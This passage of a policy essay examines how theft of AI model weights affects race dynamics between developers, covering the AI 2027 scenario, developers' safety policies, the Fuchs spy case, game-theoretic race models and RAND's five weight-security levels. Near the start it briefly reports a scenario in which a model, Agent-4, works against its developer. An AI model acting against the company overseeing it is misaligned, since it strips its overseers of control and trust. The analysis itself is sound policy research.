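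In the weeks after the theft, OpenBrain tightens its security but doesn't cut any tests. It otherwise continues as planned, with thousands of copies of Agent-2 helping to develop Agent-3. The smaller lead matters more later in the scenario, when OpenBrain finds signs that a newer model, Agent-4, is working against it. The people who have to decide whether to stop using Agent-4 know that DeepCent is only about two months behind. The scenario has two endings, one in which they slow down and one in which they don't.

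Formal race models leave out the retaliation described in *AI 2027*. A government might respond to a theft by attacking the thief or threatening war, whatever the company does about its tests. How quickly the government responds depends on how soon the theft is detected, and in the scenario OpenBrain notices it at once. *AI 2027* describes its forecasts for 2027 as much less certain than those for earlier years, and suggests events could move up to about five times faster or slower.

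The theft would shorten OpenBrain's lead less if OpenBrain already had close American competitors. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario from AI Futures Project, other American companies are only about a month behind OpenBrain when China steals Agent-2. DeepCent is more than six months behind, so even if the theft let it catch up completely, OpenBrain's lead over its nearest competitor would shrink by only a month. But with a lead that short, OpenBrain would have had little time for precautions even without the theft.

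### Commitments that depend on other developers

Many large developers have published policies that describe when they would stop developing or releasing a model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares those of 12 companies. In December 2025, nine had conditions for halting a release and eight had conditions for halting development, typically if a model gained dangerous abilities before the developer had adequate protections. Eleven of the policies covered the security of weights. Under a policy with such conditions, the theft of a dangerous model would be good evidence that the owner's protections were inadequate, and so a reason to stop. But some policies also let the developer relax its precautions if competitors do not take similar ones, and a leak could create such a competitor.

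Anthropic has changed its policy the most. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026, and press reports said the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead. The wording of version 3.4, from July 2026, is close to what the press reported but more complicated.

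Anthropic now commits to delaying its work in two situations involving "highly capable" models, meaning models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or that have probably helped double the rate of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If competitors have such models, or soon will, and Anthropic has strong evidence that all of them can make strong safety arguments, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

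If a competitor stole a highly capable model from Anthropic, both commitments could lapse. Anthropic might no longer believe it had a significant lead. It would also lack strong evidence that every competitor was being careful, unless the thief could somehow prove that it was. The policy is ambiguous here because it refers to competitors that "develop" such a model, and the thief would only have copied one. A theft by a criminal group would probably not affect either commitment, since the group is not a competing developer. A theft that Anthropic did not know about would probably not affect them either, because the commitment to delay depends on what the company believes about its lead.

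Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks pausing is appropriate, and version 3.4 adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the commitments do not cover. So although the press reports were right that Anthropic had dropped a promise, a smaller lead does not oblige it to continue.

The policy also requires Anthropic to explain how its abilities and precautions compare with its competitors' if it thinks the industry as a whole is creating a high level of risk but goes ahead partly because its own models add relatively little. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve it. Anthropic defines such a comparison as one with the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". It is unclear whether a stolen copy of its own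 model would count. Calling that risk unavoidable would be strange, because better security might have prevented it.

People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that earlier versions already warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause even if others did not. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post conceded that an earlier description of such commitments did not explicitly mention pausing alone, but thought it would be odd if a promise to delay "if needed" meant delaying only when others did too.

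GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid admitting that a model was dangerous, because the admission could require expensive precautions or a pause. Tying the commitment to a lead creates a similar problem, because a company that wants to go ahead has a reason to conclude that it has lost its lead. Even a suspected theft would make that conclusion easier to defend.

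Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if it can rigorously confirm that another frontier developer has built or released a system with High or Critical capability, the framework's two levels of dangerous ability, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

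A leak alone would not trigger this clause, because a criminal group or an insurance company with a stolen copy is not a frontier developer. A rival that sold access to the copy without filters probably would trigger it. The requirement to stay safer than that rival would then offer little protection, since almost any safeguards would be stronger than none. If a rival used a stolen copy in secret, OpenAI would struggle to confirm it. The clause also covers leaks of other companies' models, so OpenAI could lower its safeguards if a rival released a model stolen from someone else.

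Google DeepMind used vaguer wording in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The company said it might not adopt the measures it described unless other relevant organisations adopted similar ones. It could cite a thief that ignored those measures as a reason to drop them, but it did not specify what event would justify this or what it would have to do first.

A leak could also affect whether a policy treats a new model as dangerous. In the policies that METR quotes, Meta bases its thresholds on how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic plan. If a leaked model could already enable the plan, Meta could argue that a new model with the same abilities did not do so uniquely. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons instead compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of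 these weapons gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline. A later leak does not change a fixed baseline, so a company that uses one cannot cite the leak of a similar model as a reason to call its next model harmless.

### Klaus Fuchs and the hydrogen bomb

The United States lost secrets of comparable importance in the 1940s. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos as a member of the British team. In 1945 he gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed that design.

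A committee of the United States Congress concluded in 1951 that spying had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thought the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying. Both estimates cover all the Soviet spies, so Fuchs alone probably saved less time. The American lead, from the first American test to the first Soviet one, was about four years. On these estimates, it would have been between five and a half and seven years without the spies, so they removed roughly a quarter to two fifths of it.

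President Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that the United States would continue work on the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon, four days after Fuchs signed a confession in London. Historians generally trace the decision to the Soviet test, and Truman seems to have learned of the confession only after his announcement. Fuchs had more influence on what followed, because military officials realised that he had known about American hydrogen bomb research up to 1946 and feared that the Soviet Union might already be ahead. In February the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked for an all-out programme, and in March Truman approved preparations for production.

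Fears that Klaus Fuchs's spying would help the Soviet Union build a hydrogen bomb were exaggerated. The main design he knew about did not work, and American physicists did not find one that did until 1951, when he was in prison. A developer whose model leaked could similarly overestimate the threat if it assumed that whoever received the weights could do everything the developer could.

Fuchs gave the Soviet Union instructions for an atomic bomb, but it still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. Someone who steals a model's weights gets the finished product. Aschenbrenner compares this to the Nazis obtaining an exact duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos. A closer parallel to Fuchs would be an employee who passed on a company's training methods. A model that automates research can also help design its successor, which an atomic bomb can't do.

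Truman's decision is also weak evidence of whether a developer would test its models less after a leak. He was deciding whether to pursue a more powerful weapon, and a government does not lose customers if it takes longer. He also had better information about his rival than a developer might have. American aircraft detected fallout from the Soviet test within days, but a rival can use a stolen model for months without producing any signal the developer could detect.

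## When leaks, or the expectation of them, slow a race

A developer that expects a rival to steal its next model has less to gain from finishing it first. If every competitor thinks this way, weak security might slow the whole race, so improving security might speed it up. This argument appears mostly in short forum posts and comments, and no known theft has tested it. It still needs an answer because Armstrong and colleagues' race model takes the value of winning as given, and the prospect of theft would change that value.

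### A prize that others can steal

Peter Jordan argues on the Effective Altruism Forum that if anyone could easily steal any model, nobody would gain money or military advantage by training one, and AGI would arrive only if some wealthy group paid for it as a gift to the world. At the other extreme, if nobody could steal a model, the first company or country to build AGI could dominate the rest, so all of them would have a strong reason to race. The real world is between these extremes, in Jordan's view, because governments could almost certainly steal the leading companies' models but most private individuals could not. Each improvement in security reduces the number of possible thieves and makes racing a little more attractive.

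A country also has less to fear from coming second if it can soon steal a copy of the winner's model.

Suppose two countries are racing to build a model worth 100 to a country that has it alone. If both have it, it is worth 40 to each, and a country without it gets 0. If the loser has a 50% chance of stealing the model, the winner can expect 70 (half of 100 plus half of 40) and the loser 20.

The most a country would pay to turn certain defeat into certain victory is the difference in value between the two. Without theft, that is 100. With theft, it is 50, because theft lowers the value of winning from 100 to 70 and raises the value of losing from 0 to 20. Losing is worth more because theft can bring the loser to parity, which it values at 40. The last column of the table shows what a country would pay for a smaller advantage, such as extra processors that raise its chance of winning by ten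 percentage points.

| Chance of theft | Winner expects | Loser expects | Difference | Worth of a ten-point better chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 25% | 85 | 10 | 75 | 7.5 |
| 50% | 70 | 20 | 50 | 5 |
| 75% | 55 | 30 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 100% | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The value of parity does not affect this result. If it were 10 instead of 40, a 50% chance of theft would leave the winner with 55 and the loser with 5, still a difference of 50. The value of defeat does affect it. If a country valued defeat at −100 because it thought losing would lead to its conquest, the difference at a 50% chance of theft would be 100. It would then have as much reason to hurry as a country that valued defeat at 0 but could not steal the model.

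The example also assumes that both countries do equally well once they both have the model. A thief with few processors might get only 10 from its copy, while the owner still gets 80. At a 50% chance of theft, the winner would expect 90 and the loser 5, a difference of 85. The expectation of theft therefore does little to slow the race when the likely thief has few processors.

Better security on one side gives both sides more reason to hurry. Suppose each country has a 50% chance of stealing the other's model, and then country A makes its own weights impossible to steal. The difference between winning and losing rises from 50 to 80 for A, because A would keep its prize if it won, and from 50 to 70 for B, because B could no longer copy A's model if B lost.

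Jordan points out that investors do not behave as this argument predicts. OpenAI had raised $40 billion in its latest funding round, with the stated aim of building AGI, although governments could probably steal whatever it built. Perhaps investors don't expect a theft, or expect one that would cost them little. A foreign army that uses a stolen model does not take OpenAI's customers, and Banerjee doubts that a thief could make much money by selling access. The United States could therefore lose its military lead through a theft without OpenAI's shareholders losing much money, so the argument probably applies better to governments than to companies.

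Companies also compete for things that a copy of their weights can't take away, such as prestige and future business. Developers of open-weight models publish their weights, yet each still wants to have the best open model. When one releases a strong model, the others have a reason to release their next ones sooner.

A developer that expects to lose its advantage quickly may even hurry more once it has spent its money. The policy writer Dean W. Ball, quoted by the programmer and AI blogger Willison (2026), says leading developers have only a few months after a release to recover their costs before competitors catch up and profits shrink, so every week of delay hurts. Ball was writing about government limits on who may use new models, but a theft could shorten those months too.

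For example, suppose a model costs 15 to train and earns 10 a month until rivals catch up. If they take eight months, the developer earns 80, or 70 if it spends one of those months on more tests. If the developer expects a thief to be selling a copy after two months, it can expect to earn 20, or 10 with the extra month of tests, which is less than the model cost to train. The tests reduce earnings by 10 in both cases, but in the second they cause a loss, which a company with debts may be unable to accept. If the developer had expected the theft before training the model, it might not have trained it. Expecting theft could therefore lead companies to build fewer models and test each one less.

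### Expected leaks and surprise leaks

These calculations assume that both sides know about the risk of theft before they decide how fast to go. An unexpected theft can't have slowed anyone beforehand, and only shortens the lead of a developer already racing for the full prize.

We can use Armstrong and colleagues' race model to compare the effects of an expected theft and a surprise one. In the model, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity. Enmity is 1 when the winner gets 100 and the loser 0. If both sides expect a 50% chance that the loser will steal the winning model, the loser's expected payoff is 20, two-sevenths of the winner's 70, so enmity falls to five-sevenths, or about 0.71. The table shows the leader's safety level with and without that expectation, and before and after a surprise theft that cuts its lead from 0.6 to 0.2.

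| | No chance that the loser steals the winning model | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| **Lead of 0.6** | 0.6 | 0.84 |
| **Lead of 0.2, after a surprise theft** | 0.2 | 0.28 |

Expecting a theft raises the leader's safety level by two-fifths, whereas the surprise theft cuts it by two-thirds. After the surprise, the leader's safety level would return to 0.6 only if both sides thought the winning model had about an 83% chance of being stolen. This calculation makes theft look safer than it would be, because it assumes that the loser's copy of the winning model never causes a disaster of its own.

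The worst safety level, 0.2, occurs when a developer has weak security now and strong security later. Suppose a company builds a model for ordinary commercial reasons, and the model turns out to make AI research ten times as fast. A foreign government steals it at once. The company's government then protects all the company's later models. The foreign government is now close behind and can't count on stealing the winning model, so both sides have strong reason to hurry. If the company had been secure from the start, its safety level would have been 0.6.

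Someone who accepts that theft reduces the prize could therefore still want strong security as early as possible, depending on whether strong security is coming anyway. Protecting a model from a determined government may prove impossible while the model is connected to the internet and thousands of people need to work with it. In that case, both sides could go on expecting theft, and the right-hand column would describe the race better.

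A surprise theft can also make a reckless laggard more careful. Stafford and colleagues expect this when the laggard is capable, only slightly behind and a bitter enemy of the leader. They compare it to a footrace, where a runner who is a little behind and can win only by taking a shortcut has more reason to cheat than two runners who are level.

### Seeing what the rival has

People also race because they don't know how far ahead their rivals are. Suppose two countries have equally good AI, but each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other is well ahead. If being well behind would be disastrous, each will spend more on AI, then respond to the other's extra spending by spending still more. If each could examine the other's best model, they would see that they were level and might stop racing.

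Emery-Xu and colleagues give this idea some support by arguing that a country that overestimates its rival may put too much into performance and too little into safety.

Stolen weights are unusually good evidence of what a rival can do, because the thief can test them as much as it likes. An official demonstration is less convincing, since the owner could show a weaker model or instruct a strong one to underperform. But the thief can't be sure it has the owner's best model.

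A country that steals a rival's model to examine it can also use it. This makes theft different from arms control, the usual comparison, in which countries let each other count their nuclear weapons but don't hand any over. In the earlier example of developers X and Y, the theft saved Y 18 months, so X would hardly be reassured that Y now had a better idea of X's progress.

Nuclear powers can also stop at unequal numbers of warheads, because a country that can already destroy its enemy gains little from another thousand. AI may have no such stopping point, because each side could fear that the other would use the same model to build a better one.

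Also, only the thief learns about its rival from a theft. If B steals A's model, B learns how good that model is, but A learns nothing about B's own work and now has to worry that B has both that work and the stolen model.

Accurate information calms people only if they have been overestimating their rivals. Companies may instead underestimate how close others are to superintelligence, for the same reasons they underestimate how close they are themselves. A government that thought such systems were decades away might steal a model, find that it could do most AI research, and begin a crash programme. It is hard to predict which mistake people will make, and they may underestimate AI now and overreact later.

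In Armstrong and colleagues' model, telling teams each other's capabilities makes the race more dangerous on average. In a preliminary draft, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) doubt that this holds for AI at present. They argue that the danger in that model comes from teams knowing exactly what they must do to outdo each other, and from the slightest advantage guaranteeing victory. Nobody yet knows what steps will lead to the most powerful AI, so learning a rival's position may do less harm. Countries also need some information about each other to make an agreement, because they can't punish a breach they don't notice.

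### Waiting to copy

A laggard that expects to copy the leader's model may spend less on its own. Suppose it could build a model worth 100 for 70, a net gain of 30. It could instead wait and pay 10 for an attempt to steal one. If the attempt has a 50% chance of success, waiting is worth 40 on average, so the laggard waits. It would build its own model only if the chance of success fell below 40%.

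Parker Whitfill describes how this could work with AI that helps build AI. OpenAI might use a future GPT-6 to train GPT-7, and GPT-7 to train GPT-8. A follower could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9 and take the lead, without paying to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. Whitfill asks how OpenAI could stop this, legally or technically. If OpenAI kept its best model for its own staff, the follower would have to steal it.

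While the laggard waits, the race slows because the leader has no close competitor and can take more precautions. The leader may also slow the race by spending less on research if it expects its rival to get the benefit for almost nothing.

But waiting to steal a model is risky. A thief might get only one chance, as in *AI 2027*, although Banerjee writes in a separate short post that it would not be surprising if attackers had many. A government that closed its own AI programme and then failed to steal a model would have neither. Most governments would presumably rather keep their own programme and try to steal a model as well.

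If a laggard waits for a leak and puts its savings into data centres, it may look harmless for years because its own models are poor. The leader might then plan on having plenty of time for safety work, until a theft let the laggard catch up in a single day.

Experience with distillation, or training one model on another's answers, suggests that companies keep developing models even when they can copy others. Anthropic accused Chinese companies of copying Claude's abilities on a large scale, but Chinese developers have continued to train and publish their own models. This is weak evidence about the effect of stolen weights, because a model's answers are a poorer substitute for the model than its weights are. A company that could rely on getting the weights might do less of its own work.

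### Sharing knowledge on purpose

A leader can sometimes avoid a race by sharing some of its knowledge with its rival. In Stafford and Trager's model, two states are trying to reach "transformative AI", a breakthrough that would change their strategic position. In each period, each state decides whether to pay for research, which may produce a useful discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery could be the breakthrough, and the states don't know in advance how many they will need. The state that reaches it first benefits in every later period, and the other suffers.

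The states can make a deal in which the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, it ends permanently, and the two usually race. While the deal holds, the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard gets better technology without doing research. Both also suffer fewer accidents, because only the leader is experimenting and it shares only what it has already tried.

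Whether they both accept depends on the gap. In one numerical example, an active researcher has a 40% chance of a discovery in each period, and one discovery in ten is the breakthrough. In each period after the breakthrough, the winner gains 1 and the loser loses 4.

| Laggard's distance behind | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| One discovery | Accepts | Refuses, because it has a good chance of winning |
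| Two discoveries | Accepts | Accepts |
| Three or more | Refuses, because it will probably win anyway | Accepts |

If the penalty for losing is only 1 per period instead of 4, the leader refuses to share at every distance because it has so little to fear. The higher penalty makes a deal possible in the original example, but it also makes the laggard refuse when it is only one discovery behind.

Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail where sharing technology works. A laggard that receives only money falls further behind, and eventually the leader can stop paying without fear of a race. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. If it receives technology instead, it stays close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks its promise. The deal can survive even if the leader can't check for secret research, because the laggard may find that such research costs more than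 it is worth.

Stafford and Trager compare this with the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. The United States and the Soviet Union first proposed to ban the spread of weapons without offering much in return. Other countries objected, and some of them were close to being able to build a bomb, so the two superpowers had good reason to bargain. The final treaty promised these countries access to civilian nuclear technology. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 of a vast increase in the number of nuclear powers. Today about 40 countries are able to build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

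It is unclear how much of this is due to sharing, because alliances with nuclear powers also reduced many countries' need for their own weapons. Stafford and Trager cite evidence that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons, though other research found that the prospect of help persuaded some to join the treaty. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* describes a continuing debate over whether the arrangement has done more harm than good.

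A theft could make such a deal possible or end it. In the numerical example, a leak that brought the laggard from three discoveries behind to two would make the leader willing to share, but one that brought it from two behind to one would end an existing deal, because the laggard would then rather race. A thief also has promised nothing in return for what it takes, and it may get the leader's newest work, which the leader would have kept private under the deal.

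Their model also leaves out AI that speeds up research, since in it a state's chance of making a discovery does not depend on what the state already knows. If an older AI model could do much of the work of building a new one, giving the older one to the laggard would be dangerous even if the leader kept its latest model. A leader might do better to share medical or industrial uses of AI and keep all its weights to itself.

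### When leaks slow a race and when they speed it up

Theft reduces the prize only if it happens before the winner has made full use of its head start. A country that had a superintelligence to itself for three months might gain an advantage that no copy could undo, and a company might sign up customers who never leave. The winner would then get nearly the full 100 even if theft were certain. It might also rush to use its model before a thief had a copy running.

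Expected leaks are therefore most likely to slow a race between two governments that have similar numbers of processors and both think any model they build will soon be stolen. The race also has to end with that model, because if it can help build a better one, the theft starts another race in which the two sides are nearly level.

A leak is more likely to make a race dangerous if it comes as a surprise, if the copied model can do AI research, and if the owner's security improves afterwards. AI companies today seem closer to this case. Investors have not acted as if they expected ruinous theft, and Anthropic is already making its weights harder to steal. If other developers do the same, a theft before then would shorten the owner's lead but leave the later prize just as attractive.

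None of this covers what criminals might do with a leaked model, which could be dangerous even if the leading developers were moving slowly. Jordan deliberately leaves misuse aside and accepts that the case for security is much stronger for anyone mainly worried about misuse. He adds that if security were obviously poor, companies might decide not to build a dangerous ability because they could see that people would misuse it.

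## How competition leaves weights poorly protected

Companies have built powerful models even though a capable government could probably steal them. The problem is partly technical, because nobody has yet shown how to protect a model from such a government while serving it to millions of customers. But companies also put off protections they know how to build, because a competitor could spend the same time and money on a better model.

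### The five security levels

RAND sorts weight protection into five levels, based on the most capable attacker a system would probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

Level 1 should stop amateurs, including hobbyists and more experienced hackers who attack at random. Its measures are mostly ordinary good practice. Staff need more than a password to log in, they install software updates fairly promptly, and they can open only the files their work requires. A company gets much of this by renting computers from a large cloud provider.

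Level 2 should stop most professional hackers who are looking for any easy target and have not singled out the company. It requires the company to keep the weights on servers and off staff laptops, encrypt them whenever it moves them, track every copy, and pay outsiders to review its defences. It does not deal with dishonest employees, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks for a company at this level.

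Level 3 should stop organised criminals, industrial spies and disgruntled staff. The company must assume that an attacker may already have unexpected access. Employees therefore run the model through software that makes the weights hard to copy, and sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. The company also monitors its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners, and builds two independent layers of protection so that one failure does not expose the weights.

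Level 4 should stop most routine operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups, the kind the most capable countries can carry out more than 100 times a year. A company at this level isolates the computers that store the weights, uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave them, and adopts confidential computing, which protects the weights even while the model is running. It bans unauthorised devices, occasionally tests its employees' integrity and vets its investors. It also needs four layers of protection and has to put preventing leaks before its other goals.

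Level 5 should stop most of the few operations that the most capable governments treat as top priorities. Except when the model is serving customers, its weights stay on a network with no outside connection, and nobody may approach them unsupervised. The company makes its own hardware and software or buys them from extremely reliable suppliers, and it needs eight layers of protection. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet reach this level, and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

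The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about the first two levels but not about the last two. Some thought that level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a government's top-priority operation. RAND cites estimates that North Korea alone spends $400 million to $800 million a year on hacking, which lends some support to the more pessimistic view.

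### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

The Financial Times report that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 attributed that rating to unnamed people, but it also quoted Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security. She said they were "not even fully" at level 3 and well below what they would need against China, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

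Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its systems, and that Anthropic limits what it publishes about its security to avoid helping attackers. Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) includes this reply and notes that neither RAND nor OpenAI had answered Reuters' questions. Anthropic has a fair point, because an assessor without access can't see protections that a company keeps secret. But such an assessor could also miss weaknesses, so the true level of security might just as easily be lower than the rating as higher.

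Anthropic had already conceded the main point in its August 2026 risk report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page document, says the company designs its protections to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. Anthropic does not claim to stop sophisticated insiders or governments using the most advanced techniques, and says no leading developer can. This roughly matches the Financial Times' report. RAND's level 3 includes some protection against insiders, so a company that protects less well against insiders than against outside criminals might well rate just below it.

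Anthropic's risk report lists ten protections for the weights, including two-person approval for access and limits on how much data can leave the network. In the public version, Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of them without indicating which. An independent reviewer could have examined the caveats, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

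Members of Congress have also found it hard to learn how well companies protect their weights. On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley and is the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile group to access their weights, and for details of their defences. He warned that China could instantly wipe out the American lead by stealing one advanced model. Alper of Reuters reports in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that none of the companies immediately responded to a request for comment. No reply to Khanna is publicly known, and as a member of the minority party he could not force the companies to reply.

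The answers would be useful even if they revealed no successful theft. Nobody outside the companies knows how often attackers try, so any figure for the yearly chance of a theft is a guess.

### Why strong protection slows a company down

Rosen said that to resist a capable government, OpenAI and Anthropic would need to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and give fewer employees access. World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高* reports her warning that these measures would slow the companies down, make them less competitive and carry a real economic cost.

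An engineer on an ordinary network can download a new program and start an experiment within minutes. On an isolated network, someone has to check the program and bring it in, and the engineer may have to work from a particular room. Repairs also take longer. At level 5, RAND expects a company to keep outside devices off the isolated network even when engineers need one to fix an urgent product fault.

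Restricting access to the weights affects the people who improve the model. Some of RAND's experts insisted that only people numbering in the low tens should be authorised to access the weights, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible. RAND suggests that better software would ease the conflict, because most researchers need to run and test a model but not copy it. A company still has to write that software, and researchers have to work within its current limits.

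Supply-chain checks conflict most directly with racing. A company that wants more processors quickly will rent them wherever they are available, and Anthropic warns in its risk report that protection gets harder as new capacity comes online at providers whose security varies. More suppliers also mean more people to trust. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had been using models, including the powerful Mythos Preview, beyond their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the contractors took no weights, but that the unauthorised access lasted several weeks.

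Suppose two developers are equally advanced and stronger security slows research by a tenth. If only one adopts it, that developer is 1.2 months behind after one year and 3.6 months after three. If both adopt it, they stay level, but both progress more slowly.

### What the company saves and what everyone saves

A company may decline to buy security that would be worth the price for the world as a whole. As an invented example, suppose that measures costing $5 billion a year would cut the yearly chance of a theft from 10% to 2%, and that a theft would cost the owner $20 billion and everyone else $200 billion. The measures would reduce the owner's expected losses by only $1.6 billion a year, which is less than their price, but they would reduce total expected losses by $17.6 billion a year.

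| | Owner | Everyone, including the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a theft | $20 billion | $220 billion |
| Expected yearly saving (8% of the loss) | $1.6 billion | $17.6 billion |
| Cost of the measures | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Net result | −$3.4 billion | +$12.6 billion |

The owner declines the measures because they would leave it $3.4 billion worse off. The chance of at least one theft in five years is about 41% without them, compared with less than 10% with them.

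Much of the loss could fall on others, as a recent warning shows. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency said that discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, although it and other agencies said the risk was not immediate and widespread. World Journal explains that a hostile government that stole these discoveries or made them itself could in theory decrypt much sensitive Western data. Banks, governments and private citizens would suffer most of the damage.

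The same reasoning may explain why companies have stopped near level 3. Suppose $1 billion of the $5 billion pays for protection against criminals, which alone cuts the chance of a theft from 10% to 4%. This protection saves the owner $1.2 billion, so the owner buys it. The other $4 billion would pay for protection against governments, which would cut the chance from 4% to 2%. That would save the owner only $0.4 billion, so the owner doesn't buy it, even though it would save everyone together $4.4 billion.

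### What a theft costs the owner

The owner's loss may be much larger than $20 billion. Customers could leave for a cheaper copy, and those who give the company confidential files might wonder how safe those files are after it lost its most valuable asset. In the example, the owner would buy the full set of measures out of self-interest alone if a theft would cost it more than $62.5 billion. For a company worth $1 trillion, that is a plausible fall in value of a little over 6%.

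But a theft damages the owner's reputation only if people find out about it. If half of all thefts stay secret and do the owner no commercial harm, the loss from each discovered theft would have to exceed $125 billion before the full set was worth buying. A company concerned about revenue and reputation therefore has a good reason to guard against criminals who would sell or publish the weights, but a weaker reason to guard against spies, who would keep the theft secret and not compete for its customers.

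Companies also win fewer customers through good security than they should, because customers can't easily compare one company's defences with another's. Anthropic has sound reasons to withhold details of its defences, but a careless company can give the same reasons for withholding its own.

### Two companies that would both prefer to be secure

Even a company with no rivals would decline these security measures, because most of the damage from a leak falls on other people. Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that adopts the measures also risks falling behind its rivals.

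Suppose $4 billion of the $5 billion is business that a careful company, A, would lose to a less careful rival, B, while A's products were delayed. If both adopted the measures, neither would take business from the other, so each would pay only the remaining $1 billion and still save $1.6 billion in expected losses from theft. The table shows the results in billions of dollars, with A's first.

| | B adopts the measures | B does not |
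|---|---|---|
| **A adopts the measures** | 0.6, 0.6 | −3.4, 4 |
| **A does not** | 4, −3.4 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one facing two customers with a leaked model. A promise between the companies would be just as hard to police, because each keeps its defences secret.

An enforceable agreement between companies would address the business they take from each other, but not the damage to everyone else. If the security measures cost $3 billion instead of $1 billion, both companies would decline them even with a guarantee that the other would adopt them, although society would still be better off with the measures in place.

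### How one leak can lead to another

Competition can lead a developer to put off security work, and a leak that shortens its lead can make it put off that work again. Suppose a developer has an eight-month lead, and a security upgrade would delay its next model by three months. It would still be five months ahead after the upgrade, but it decides to wait for a quieter time. A rival then steals its current model and cuts the lead to two months. The same upgrade would now leave the developer a month behind, so it waits again, and its next model is as easy to steal as the last one.

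Stealing weights also becomes more attractive as developers check their customers more carefully and make distillation harder, according to Anthropic's risk report, because these measures make it more expensive to get a model's abilities by other means. A developer that restricts these other routes without also protecting its weights may therefore face more determined thieves.

The evidence for this loop is uneven. World Journal reports that security experts blame weak protection on cost, the wish to stay competitive and too little government involvement, but nobody has measured how much each contributes. Competition cannot fully explain the lack of level 5 security, which RAND considered out of reach for everyone. It better explains why companies have not done everything they could at levels 3 and 4. The idea that a developer would put off security work again after a theft is conjecture,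 since no leading closed developer is known to have had its weights stolen.

A theft could also break the loop by raising the owner's estimate of the risk. Suppose the owner had put the yearly chance of theft at 10% and now puts it at 40%. If the measures still remove four-fifths of the risk, they would now save the owner $6.4 billion a year, which is more than they cost. Companies sometimes act before a theft. Anthropic, for example, postponed a training run by six weeks, partly to improve security.

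### Common minimum standards

A law requiring every leading developer to reach the same security level would remove the advantage of being less careful than rivals. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who once led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, told the Financial Times that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". The day before Khanna's letters, President Trump said that technology executives had agreed to voluntary standards for AI. Voluntary standards are better than none, but each company in the table would still have a reason to ignore them.

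RAND's levels would be an obvious starting point for such a law, but RAND warns that they are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A company could carry out every measure on a list and still have a gap that the list does not cover, and extra spending elsewhere would not make up for it. Inspectors would therefore need to examine the company's systems, and Anthropic says RAND did not have that access. The inspectors would also need close vetting, because they would learn where the weaknesses were.

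A legal duty to report thefts would be easier to write. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a regulatory framework that counts the unauthorised removal of a model's weights as a "critical safety incident". If developers had to disclose such incidents, they would find it harder to keep a discovered theft secret and would have more reason to prevent one. The duty wouldn't cover thefts that developers never noticed, and it might discourage them from looking hard for thefts.

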